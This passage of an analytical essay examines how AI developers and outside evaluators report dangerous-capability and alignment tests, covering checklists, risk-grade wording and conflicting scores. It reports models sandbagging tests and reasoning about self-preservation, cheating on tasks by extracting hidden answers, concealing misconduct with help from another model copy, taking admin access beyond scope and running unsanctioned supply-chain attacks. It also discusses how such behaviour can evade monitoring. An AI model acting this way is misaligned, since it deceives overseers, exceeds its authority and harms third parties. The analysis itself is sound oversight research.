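- Full details of elicitation: some reports gave basic information, but too little to judge whether more effort would have produced a higher score.
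- Falsification conditions, meaning the evidence that would have led the developer to a different conclusion: Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but didn't explain how results would combine into a higher or lower risk rating.

The three reports were among the most detailed of their time. Reed and colleagues left out some other companies because they had published no report on their flagship model or had written too little about these tests to compare, so the industry as a whole would have scored worse. The three reports also come from a single season, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was getting more detailed.

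### One result from 2026, item by item

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra supports that impression. In 2025, Reed and colleagues suggested that OpenAI share more openly the indicative thresholds it set internally. The Astra card gives one for SecureBio's virology test. The table matches some of the facts OpenAI published about that test to the STREAM items they address, and shows what each fact leaves unclear on its own.

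| STREAM item | Published for Astra | Still open from this fact alone |
|---|---|---|
| Result that would rule the ability in | A threshold of 31%, roughly the score of the 80th-percentile expert | Whether passing two of the four biology tests, instead of three, would have led to the same rating |
| Number of questions and scoring rule | 322 questions, with credit only for choosing every true statement and no false ones | Little, for a reader who only wants to interpret the score |
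| Human baseline | 36 virologists, who averaged 22.1% | How far the experts' working conditions matched the model's |
| Results under other conditions | 55.78%, or 63.11% with refusals counted as successes | What Astra would have scored if it had answered everything |
| Elicitation | OpenAI describes its capability results as a lower bound | How far the model's real ability lies above that bound |

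The difference between the two scores implies that Astra refused about 7% of the questions, or roughly 24 of the 322. If it had answered those as accurately as the rest, it would have scored about 60%. Neither published score matches a whole number of questions out of 322, so both are probably averages over several runs. If the graders marked each answer either right or wrong, it would take at least five complete runs to produce both scores. STREAM asks developers to state the number of runs so that readers don't have to infer it.

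The effect of elicitation can't be worked out this way. SecureBio measured o3 at 44% on the version of the test that requires identifying every true statement. Astra's 55.78% is about 12 points higher, but the two scores don't show how much of the gain came from a better model and how much from better prompts or more computing power during the test. Reconstructing Astra's result would require the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts at each question and the rule for choosing a final answer.

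Those details hardly matter for this conclusion, because Astra scored almost 25 points above the threshold and more effort to bring out its ability would only have widened the gap. They matter much more for the four tests of OpenAI's Critical level in biology, where Astra fell below every threshold, because weak elicitation may explain a low score. Developers should therefore give more detail when a result is reassuring than when it is alarming. The STREAM checklist has the same items for both, although Reed and colleagues put special weight on stating what evidence would have led to a higher risk rating.

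### The commitments behind the reports

Readers learn little from even a complete account of a test if the developer's safety framework is vague about what should follow. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies for SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, that cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs that process. They published each company's score on every criterion, with supporting quotations and their reasoning.

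Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best score among its peers on every criterion would have reached 54%. The gap between this combined best and the median was widest in governance, at 75% versus 20%. In risk analysis the combined best was only 39%, which may mean that companies don't yet know how to do it well.

Companies got some of their lowest scores in the areas that readers of system cards most depend on. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Thresholds often used words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition, so a reader could know every detail of a test and still not know whether the model had crossed the threshold. Most companies scored near zero on committing to look for unknown risks, which suggests that system cards will mostly cover dangers the companies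 have already listed.

The frameworks also left many decisions open. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and it wasn't clear who had the final say. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Some commitments had weakened between versions, and without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders couldn't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat. Stelling and colleagues think the frameworks may work better as tools for the companies' own planning than as promises the public can hold them to.

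Low scores were partly predictable, because the field is young and the criteria came from much older industries. Stelling and colleagues scored whether a commitment was written down, not how good it was or whether the company kept it. A company with careful but unwritten practices would therefore score badly, while one that wrote an impressive framework and ignored it would score well.

### Results from a single source

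Researchers can score a few dozen documents by hand, but not the whole published record. *Evaluation Cards*, a 2026 proposal by Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, combines benchmark descriptions, test-run records and model information in a public database. The team based its checklist on 52 papers about evaluation practice and refined the tool through interviews with evaluators, engineers and policy staff. They then applied it to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Most of those models can't be frontier models, so the findings describe AI reporting in general.

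The database shows whether a result comes with the settings needed to repeat it, how complete its documentation is, who reported it, and whether it can fairly be compared with other results. In 96.5% of cases, at least one basic setting was missing, such as the prompt template or the temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's answers. Where a developer and an outsider both reported on the same thing, the outsiders filled in 16.6% of these fields and the developers none. The median benchmark's documentation was 10.7% complete.

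For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers usually have nothing to check a developer's figure against. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. A single reported score is therefore often a poor guide to what another tester would find. This doesn't mean half of all published scores are wrong, because people may choose to repeat a test because they doubt the result, and different settings can produce different scores without any error. *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers*, a guide from the EvalEval Coalition, the research group behind the project, advises officials to treat a company's safety score as "a claim, not an audited fact".

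Unreported evaluations are a harder problem. Ghosh and colleagues observe that developers report inconsistent sets of evaluations, which leaves gaps that are "extremely difficult to define". Their checklist includes preregistration, in which testers publish a plan before they run a test, so readers could notice if the results never appeared. But the database includes only published information and leaves plans made before a test to separate preregistration systems. Readers can use it to find reported scores that lack confidence intervals, but not to discover that a developer ran ten tests and reported three.

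The EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* describes an empty field as "a claim not made", not an error. Disclosure theory supports a harsher reading in some cases. A company can benefit from silence when readers are unsure whether it has bad news, but testers always know how many runs they did and which version of the model they used, so if those facts are missing, either the writer left them out deliberately or nobody thought to include them. Carelessness is a plausible explanation for a missing temperature setting, but much less so for a missing confidence interval on a score just below a capability threshold.

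### Why developers leave things out

Developers withhold details of dangerous-capability tests to avoid helping attackers or giving away valuable methods to competitors. They also want to keep the tests valid, since later models may score well only because published questions and answers were in their training data.

The standards make allowances for all of these. Reed and colleagues suggest removing only the most sensitive part of a sample question, such as the name of a pathogen, which OpenAI did in a 2024 study of biological threats. They also point out that publishing one question spoils far less of a test than publishing all of them. For elicitation, they suggest that a developer publish what it can and show the full details to an independent third party, who then states publicly whether the work followed good practice. STREAM gives credit for information withheld as sensitive if a third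 party vouches for it in this way. *Audit Cards* also accepts redactions and lets evaluators describe their staff's backgrounds anonymously and in aggregate.

Having a third party vouch for a developer's claims solves the secrecy problem only if readers can trust the third party. *Audit Cards* found that few of the reports it scored contained enough information about the evaluator's dependence on the developer for readers to judge whether to trust the evaluator. An attestation should therefore include the terms on which the evaluator worked with the developer.

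Secrecy can't explain all of the gaps. Publishing the number of runs, the level of agreement between graders or the time allowed for interpreting the results would barely help an attacker. Developers also leave out different details. Google DeepMind published confidence intervals but not human baselines, while its competitors did the reverse. When one company publishes a detail without apparent harm, another that withholds it should have to explain why. Some omissions probably have more ordinary causes, such as information being split among engineers, safety staff and communications teams, with nobody responsible for assembling it.

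### What a score can miss

A checklist can show that a report is missing information, but not whether the information it contains is misleading. OpenAI's o3 report stated that the virology test was multiple-choice, with the model picking a single answer. On that version, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, which suggested no progress. SecureBio later tested both models on a harder version, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Scores on the easier version may have reached their ceiling. OpenAI hadn't hidden anything, and SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out. But a reader relying on the accurate, clearly labelled result would have wrongly concluded that o3 was no better than o1 on virology.

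These scores don't measure the quality of the testing either. *Audit Cards* scored only how thoroughly a report described its process, so a report could earn full marks for review by disclosing that it had no outside review and justifying that choice. An excellent evaluation with a two-page write-up would score badly. The scores also don't show whether a developer's conclusion follows from its evidence, a question that close readers of system cards have examined.

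Checklists can also reward length. In the *Audit Cards* sample, Meta's paper on Llama 3 scored 1.11 and its shorter model card 0.78, although both describe the same model. Google DeepMind's paper on Gemma 2 scored 0.67 and the card 0.56. Part of a document's score therefore reflects what kind of document it is. A developer could raise its score by adding definitions and background without revealing anything that would change a reader's mind. Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, argues from a close reading of release documents that longer reports won't solve the problem, because they can still omit the evidence that matters most to a release decision.

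A high overall score can also hide missing information. Apollo Research's report scored 1.22, one of the higher scores in the sample, with full marks for its scope, methods, justifications, limitations and review. It scored zero on who the evaluators were, what access they had and how the developer had selected and paid them. Those three items are a better guide to an evaluation's independence than the overall score.

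The choice of items also reflects the scorers' priorities. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti all helped write STREAM, and *Audit Cards* scored reports against its own template. SaferAI's criteria follow a risk-management framework whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on the scoring. A low score therefore measures a document's distance from an ideal that its writers hadn't necessarily accepted and that, for the spring 2025 reports, hadn't yet been published. This is a good reason to look at the individual marks, which readers can check against the documents, before the totals.

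Finally, *Audit Cards* acknowledges that its template could burden small organisations and evaluators working to tight deadlines. A team that has four days with a model may have to choose between running another test and reporting the finished ones more fully. But it can write some items before testing starts, such as who is paying and who may edit the report. Reports in the sample left these items out most often.

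## What the wording of the reports tells a reader

A complete report can still leave readers unsure what the developer concluded. Suppose two companies publish the same test scores. One adds that its model stayed below a stated threshold, and the other adds that the risk "remains low". Both statements would count as conclusions on a checklist, but a later test could contradict only the first. Readers can test such a statement by asking whether the developer would have worded it differently if the model had been more dangerous.

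### Five kinds of qualification

The qualifications in system cards and evaluators' reports differ in how much they tell a reader:

- A numerical range shows how much a result might change if the testers repeated the test. In its card for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and carries out tasks, OpenAI gave 95% confidence intervals and warned that its method can make them too narrow when a test has few questions.
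- A limit on scope tells readers where a result applies. Apollo Research measured strong sabotage abilities in the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, but only on short tasks in which it had told the model to commit sabotage. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) includes these limits and adds that the tests didn't show whether the model could reliably hide what it was doing.
- A threshold phrase, such as "cannot rule out", has consequences under the developer's safety framework.
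- An undefined grade, such as "low" or "very low", ranks a risk without saying what separates the ranks.
- Some wording would fit any result. On 9 September 2026 OpenAI added to the Astra card that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". That is a sensible warning, but it is true of every model anyone has tested, so it reveals nothing about Astra in particular.

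Adding detail can make up for an empty phrase. In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, OpenAI reported low rates of covert deception and cautioned that "low" does not mean "zero", which is always true. But it also reported Apollo's finding that the model sometimes did badly on purpose in biology or chemistry tests, even when its instructions gave it no reason to. In some cases the model reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its release. These details are informative because Apollo might have found none of this.

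### "Cannot rule out"

Out of context, "cannot rule out" could describe any test result, because no test can prove that a model lacks an ability. Safety frameworks give the phrase a meaning by attaching a consequence to it. Under Anthropic's policy in 2025, the company had to add stronger protections if a model reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it.

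In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, called ASL-3, which are meant to stop people from using the model to make weapons of mass destruction and to stop criminals from stealing it. The company wrote that it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed them. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that "we're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky". He worried that the model might help novice terrorists build far more destructive weapons than they could alone.

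Readers learned something from the phrase, because Anthropic didn't apply it to every model. It had cleared Claude Sonnet 3.7 earlier, and it cleared Claude Sonnet 4, which it released alongside Opus 4. But the phrase also let Anthropic leave open whether Opus 4 had reached the threshold. The company promised more testing and said it might remove the protections if Opus 4 proved to be below the threshold. Once protections are in place, a developer has less reason to run the tests that would show whether they were necessary.

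Two months later OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry, but said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The test results were mixed. The agent did no better than earlier models on SecureBio's virology questions, and it scored below the median expert on a test about laboratory protocols. It got four of ten very hard biology questions right, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3, but SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, so the comparison favoured the agent. Seven outside experts thought the agent could substantially help graduate students, but they found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

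OpenAI's reason for the High label was that its earlier models had been close to the threshold, and that several small improvements could together carry a model across it. This is a sound argument for caution. But hardly any test could provide "definitive evidence", which would probably require a trial with real novices. OpenAI could truthfully have written the same sentence about a somewhat weaker model or a much stronger one. In August 2025 it used the sentence again, almost word for word, for GPT-5. Readers who had seen it in July learned little from it except that GPT-5 would get the same safeguards.

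People who praised the decision were praising the safeguards. Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said publicly that the company had activated them despite lacking definitive evidence (Fortune, 2025). *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, lists the decision among practices that other developers could copy.

OpenAI tied the phrase to a clearer rule in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. It had studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding advanced flaws, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It chose a test for each skill. Passing all three tests was "necessary but not sufficient" for a model to be High in cybersecurity, so OpenAI could not rule out that a model that passed was High. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model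 to pass all three. The table compares it with its predecessor on OpenAI's tests and Irregular's.

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: professional hacking puzzles | About the same | About the same |
| OpenAI: CVE-Bench, flaws in web applications | 87% | 90% |
| OpenAI: Cyber Range, attacks on simulated networks | 8 of 15 scenarios | 12 of 15 scenarios |
| Irregular: network attacks | 68% | 86% |
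| Irregular: finding and exploiting flaws | 75% | 72% |
| Irregular: evading detection | 52% | 53% |

OpenAI said GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency, which it measured with CVE-Bench. GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex differ by three percentage points on that test, or about three attempts out of 102, since OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each. The Cyber Range results improved much more, but Irregular found a large gain in only one of its three categories, and GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in another Irregular test, which involved planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. Readers could conclude that GPT-5.3-Codex had crossed OpenAI's threshold, but not that it was much better at every part of hacking.

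OpenAI also wrote in this card that it could rule out High for AI self-improvement. That makes the cautious phrase about hacking more informative, because OpenAI evidently didn't apply it to every risk it assessed.

OpenAI's position was that it could not be certain GPT-5.3-Codex had high cybersecurity abilities, but the announcement left out this uncertainty. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that the model was the first "that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", and Fortune (2026) explained this as OpenAI's belief about the model's abilities.

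Astra is the case in which the developer went on to say whether its model had reached the threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It had concluded this the night before from preliminary tests and expert assessments, and it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. On 18 August it wrote that Astra "may meet" the threshold (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026), and on 1 September it announced that it now believed Astra did.

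In those 25 days OpenAI gathered evidence directly relevant to its definition of Critical. It built a test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. During the test Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user account.

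In all four cases, the developer added safeguards or restrictions, so the phrase is a good guide to what the company will do. It is a weaker guide to what the model can do, because Astra is the only model that its developer later found to meet the threshold. One confirmed case is too few to estimate how often the phrase is a false alarm, and a developer has little reason to announce that it was too careful. Some false alarms are desirable, because a company that never raised one would be waiting too long to act.

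OpenAI made a bolder statement in its November 2025 card for an earlier coding model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The card said that the model was not High in cybersecurity but that OpenAI expected models to cross the threshold "in the near future". OpenAI began treating a model as High within about three months. The statement was closer to a real forecast because progress could have stalled, but OpenAI gave no date and judged for itself whether the forecast came true.

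### Risk grades

Anthropic grades its models for alignment risk, the risk that a model's own unintended actions will contribute to a catastrophe. It described this risk as "very low, but not completely negligible" in its 2025 pilot report on Claude Opus 4, and used nearly the same words for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. That spring it kept the grade at "very low" for Claude Mythos Preview but added that the risk was higher than before. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June, gives the same grade and adds that the risk was higher than for previous Sonnet models.

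None of these statements gives a probability or an upper limit for "very low". A reader could tell that the risk was rising, but not how much further it could rise before the grade changed. The comparisons were more useful than the grade, because "higher than for previous models" is a definite claim that Anthropic had no obvious commercial reason to make.

Wording also varied with the scope of the claim. In the summary of its card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic (2026) wrote that catastrophic risks from releasing the model "remain low". That statement covered weapons and automated research as well as alignment. Anthropic still rated alignment risk alone "very low", as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Claude Opus 4.8*. Someone who read only the summary could easily have thought that the alignment rating had changed.

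Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, relied on the "very low" risk grade that the company had given a more capable model, Claude Fable 5. Three weeks later, in August, Anthropic raised its estimate to "low" in a Risk Report. The new grade was in place before Opus 5.5 came out in September, though a reader who compared the cards for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 might conclude that the newer model was more dangerous.

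In its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributed the change to "increased uncertainty" after disclosures about how its models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. The grade therefore seems to reflect both the risk that Anthropic's analysis implies and the company's confidence in that analysis. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% if the analysis is right and 1% if it is wrong. A company that is 90% confident in its analysis should put the risk at 0.19%. If its confidence drops to 60%, its estimate should more than double, to 0.46%, even though it has learned nothing new about how the model would cause a catastrophe.

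A similar change can occur even when the grade stays the same. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security specialist's reading of the document, notes that the grade for automated research stayed at "low" but "with noticeably less conviction", because models had become too capable for the best tests. Readers could not have seen this from the grades, because Anthropic did not publish its confidence separately.

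The press conveyed the grade more accurately than it had OpenAI's phrase. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic still considered the most serious risks low, but not as low as in its last report.

### What close readers found

One critic compared the conclusions in the spring 2025 reports with the evidence and argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly failed to explain why their results implied safety. OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of helping novices create biological threats, although o3 matched or beat the experts on most of the biology tests. Anthropic reported that Opus 4 generally did better than an older model in three simulated network attacks, but didn't say how much better.

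The critic also argued that the companies weren't getting the best performance from their models. On one set of AI research tasks, a version of Claude Sonnet scored 0.21 when Anthropic tested it, but the same version had scored 0.51 when METR did. Google DeepMind's score on another research test rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when it allowed the model several attempts.

OpenAI's later cards address part of this criticism. The three-test rule for GPT-5.3-Codex let readers see which results would lead to a High label, and OpenAI explained why even a model that passed might not deserve the label. But the improvement was uneven. In *ChatGPT Agent*, a review of that model's card, the same critic noted that OpenAI's standard for protecting a High model from theft was so vague that a claim to meet it was "basically unfalsifiable from the outside", a problem that more detail about tests doesn't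 solve.

Another reader asked a more basic question about the Claude 4 system card. If a company had released a deceptive model after wrongly convincing itself that it had done enough checks, wouldn't its system card look much the same? This is a question about the likelihood ratio. The reader was mainly concerned that Anthropic seemed to test successive versions, use the results to guide training, and release a version that passed. Apollo Research had advised against deploying an early version of Opus 4 because the model schemed and deceived so often, and Apollo never tested the final version.

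A rough calculation shows why repeated testing matters. Suppose a well-behaved model passes a set of tests 90% of the time and a deceptive one passes 20% of the time. A pass on the first attempt is then 4.5 times as likely for the good model. Now suppose the developer can try up to five versions and releases the first that passes. Almost every good model gets through, but so do 67% of the deceptive ones, and the ratio falls to about 1.5. (This assumes that each version passes or fails independently of the others. If deceptive versions tend to fail the same tests, repetition does less damage.)

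An Anthropic employee who had worked on the assessment replied that the company had mostly searched for bad behaviour with changing methods rather than a fixed set of tests, and had not pushed hard to make the model pass. He also said that his confidence in Opus 4 came mainly from its limited abilities, and that the alignment assessment wasn't meant to prove the model safe. If so, the assessment deserves less weight than its length suggests, and the argument about abilities deserves more, though that argument will get weaker as models improve.

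In its 9 September revision of the Astra card, OpenAI explained which alignment tests it had built after training and how one of them related to the training itself. This helps readers weigh the results, because a model's success on a test it couldn't have trained for is much better evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

Critics of the Claude Opus 4.6 system card took most of their material from the card itself. One critic noted that Anthropic's tests could no longer cleanly rule out that the model had reached the next autonomy threshold. In one experimental setup, the model made a program run 427 times as fast, when the threshold for that task was 100 times. Anthropic therefore based its decision about the threshold mainly on a survey of 16 people at the company and on general impressions. Anthropic also admitted that it had failed to bring out the model's full ability in a test of rare,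 covert sabotage, and that this undermined its confidence in the results. The critic wrote the analysis with help from four AI models, including Opus 4.6, but its main points rest on Anthropic's own admissions.

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) raised a different objection to the same card. Anthropic thought that a model hiding something would probably reveal it at least occasionally in its written reasoning. He replied that nobody should count on this continuing, and that it might stop being true exactly when the danger became serious.

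In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi was unconvinced by Anthropic's explanation of why the model fell short of automating AI research. The model had failed some experiments partly because it wasted time, in one case sitting idle for eight hours of a 24-hour study. Thezvi argued that what matters is "what a smart user can elicit", and that a smart user would have stepped in. The objection is strong if better instructions would have fixed the problem. Anthropic could have settled the matter by rerunning the failed experiments with closer supervision and publishing both sets of results.

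Close readers find more to criticise in a candid card than in a thin one, so the number of faults they list is a poor measure of a company's honesty. In *GPT 5.5* (thezvi), Mowshowitz complained that OpenAI's card for that model revealed "relatively little" about what was going on. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi), he called the August report a moderately positive update despite some alarming disclosures, because Anthropic hadn't been obliged to make them. His judgment was conditional on the company not silently leaving out the worst.

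### Why careful writers qualify

Much of the uncertainty in these reports is real, and a blunt statement can mislead as badly as a vague one. METR described this problem in a note on how it communicates research. It had published a trend in the length of tasks that AI models can complete, based on software tasks that a computer can score, but many people thought the trend applied to all kinds of tasks. The paper discussed its limits at length, but METR later wished it had stated them more clearly in places like the blog post.

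In 2025, METR found that experienced software developers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them. It suspected that the slowdown might not hold for other kinds of work or for later models. It was more confident of a second finding, that the developers had overestimated how much the tools helped them. METR considered putting the second finding first but decided that this would play down an effect it had measured. It titled the main chart with the slowdown and put as much context as it could into the title and subtitle, including the developers' experience and the size of their projects.

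METR tries to give the most accurate description it can at every length, from a single sentence to the full paper. It rejected publishing only the lesson it considered correct, because that would mislead people whenever its own views were wrong. It also rejected publishing only the data, because hurried readers would draw predictable wrong conclusions. Leaving out a summary wouldn't help either, since someone who knew less about the study would write one.

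Qualifications that tell readers where a result applies are useful if they appear in the sentence people will repeat, and less useful on page 90. OpenAI explained in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card that passing its three tests did not prove the model was High, but Altman left this out of his post, and far more people read posts than system cards. He could have written, "We are treating this model as High because it passed our three warning tests, although we aren't sure it is."

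### Do evaluators write in code?

There appears to be no public direct evidence that evaluators softened a specific phrase in a published evaluation and relied on insiders to understand what they meant. Such evidence would be an early draft with blunter wording, messages in which the parties negotiated the phrase, or an evaluator's admission that it had a private meaning. Some readers suspect that evaluators do this to stay on good terms with developers. Evaluators do have that motive, but the motive alone doesn't show that they did it.

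The indirect evidence is weak. According to OpenAI's summary of Apollo's findings on GPT-5.3-Codex, Apollo noted that the results "may reduce confidence in safety arguments that rely primarily on inability". A specialist would understand that developers could no longer count on such a model being too weak to sabotage their work, but most other readers would not. Still, the sentence is ordinary technical prose, and the same passage reports an average sabotage score of 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2. An evaluator who wanted to hide the message would be unlikely to put those scores next to it.

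There is better evidence that evaluators can criticize a developer bluntly and have the criticism published. After reviewing Anthropic's argument that the risk from automated research was very low, METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Apollo advised just as directly against deploying the early version of Opus 4, and Anthropic published the advice. These cases don't show how often other evaluators held back, because readers can't see what an evaluator decided to leave out.

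Readers can also go wrong by treating every criticism of a developer's reasoning as a coded warning about its model. METR's sentence was about the quality of an argument, and a weak argument can have a true conclusion. Anthropic reported that both review teams in the 2025 pilot agreed with its assessment of the level of risk but doubted some of the reasoning and evidence.

Researchers could look for coded language more systematically by collecting uses of a phrase such as "may reduce confidence" from several years of evaluators' reports and checking whether it appears mostly beside the worst scores. If it did, the phrase would have a meaning that regular readers could learn but newcomers would miss.

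### Rewriting a vague sentence

Anthropic wrote in the summary of its June 2026 system card that "Sonnet 5 poses very low alignment risk, though higher than for previous Sonnet models". The first half of that sentence is almost impossible to disprove, since even a catastrophe would only suggest that it was wrong. A year without one wouldn't prove it right either.

Adding a probability helps but is not enough. If Anthropic had put the chance of a catastrophe within a year at less than 1 in 1,000, readers would know what "very low" meant and could compare it with other risks. But a year without a catastrophe would be likely even if the true chance were 1 in 20, so it would do little to test the estimate. The sentence also needs a prediction about a more common event that would give early warning of the danger.

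A version that could turn out false might read (with invented figures): "We think there is a less than 1 in 1,000 chance that Sonnet 5 will cause a catastrophe through its own unintended actions in the next year. We also expect it to try to bypass a security control in fewer than 1 in 100,000 monitored sessions, and we will publish the count. If the rate is higher, we will raise our estimate of the chance of catastrophe."

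The prediction allows for fewer than ten attempts in a million sessions, so 40 attempts would show that it was wrong. A poor monitor could miss most attempts and make the prediction look right, so Anthropic would also have to plant test cases and report what share the monitor caught. If the monitor caught half of the test cases, five recorded attempts would suggest that about ten had taken place, which would be enough to put the prediction in doubt.

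## When developers and outsiders report on the same model

Readers who can't rerun a developer's tests can sometimes compare its account with one by an outsider who examined the same model. The two sides often disagree because they tested different versions, used different settings or counted the results differently. Readers need to check those details before judging who was more candid.

### Astra's two scores on one benchmark

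ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules a model has to work out by playing. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a score of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. With the Standard harness, Astra carried forward only the notes it kept. The Provider Adapter preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories, so Astra could reuse earlier work. That run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the Standard run.

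OpenAI claimed that Astra "saturates" the benchmark, which fits its score of 99.9% but not its score of 62.7%. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, also quoted Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, who wrote that the model had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark. He based this on Astra needing fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Both scores and the praise came from ARC Prize, the outside tester, but OpenAI chose which to emphasise.

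The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above the 62.7% it scored in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Many news stories, including The Next Web's own launch coverage, as it admitted, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored in the Standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still an eightfold improvement. OpenAI had argued in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that Sol also did far better when it could keep its reasoning.

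Both scores are valid, but they have different uses. Someone comparing models from different companies needs the Standard harness score, while a customer whose software retains Astra's reasoning will get performance closer to the 99.9% score. For a test of dangerous abilities, the higher score would be the relevant one, since an attacker would use whichever setup worked best. But OpenAI has more reason to look for the best setup when a high score is good publicity than when it would require expensive safeguards. Developers should therefore describe the harness in their dangerous-capability results too, since it can change a score by 37 points.

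### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

Scoring rules made an even bigger difference when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026. OpenAI gave METR access to the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw chain of thought. METR wanted to estimate Sol's time horizon, the length of task it could complete half the time, but caught Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

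| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure probably understates what Sol can do, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the top of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work. A summary that gave only the 11.3-hour figure would have accurately reported the result of METR's usual method, but it would have misled readers by omitting that METR did not consider the figure robust.

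METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and was below OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. METR relied on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This makes the conclusion less independent than METR's own tests, since a mistake in OpenAI's scores could have affected both organisations' judgements.

METR also took some reassurance from incidents OpenAI had told it about, in which Sol cheated or concealed misconduct, including by trying to have another copy of the model hide evidence. METR reasoned that a company able to catch these incidents would probably catch more dangerous tendencies as well. It published this reasoning on 26 June. That same day, according to a report OpenAI released in August, agents in an OpenAI evaluation gained administrator access to an internal software repository. OpenAI's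 monitoring of models' reasoning had concentrated on internal coding work rather than research runs like that one. METR had seen only incidents that OpenAI caught, so it could not tell what OpenAI was missing. It had acknowledged that checking whether models were learning to evade monitoring would require deep access to internal systems.

In September, when OpenAI had a replacement for Sol to promote, it said that Sol had gone beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, compared with 0% for Astra, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. METR had described Sol's tendency to cheat and conceal more than two months earlier. Developers have less to lose by criticising a model once its successor is ready, so outside reports may be most useful while a model is still the company's best.

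### How well Astra stays within its limits

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes Astra as a clear improvement on Sol, better aligned and better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more severe kinds of misaligned behaviour.

On 28 September, UK AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which target software that other programs depend on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. UK AISI tested a pre-release version against simulated targets and switched off the classifiers that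 OpenAI uses to block hacking.

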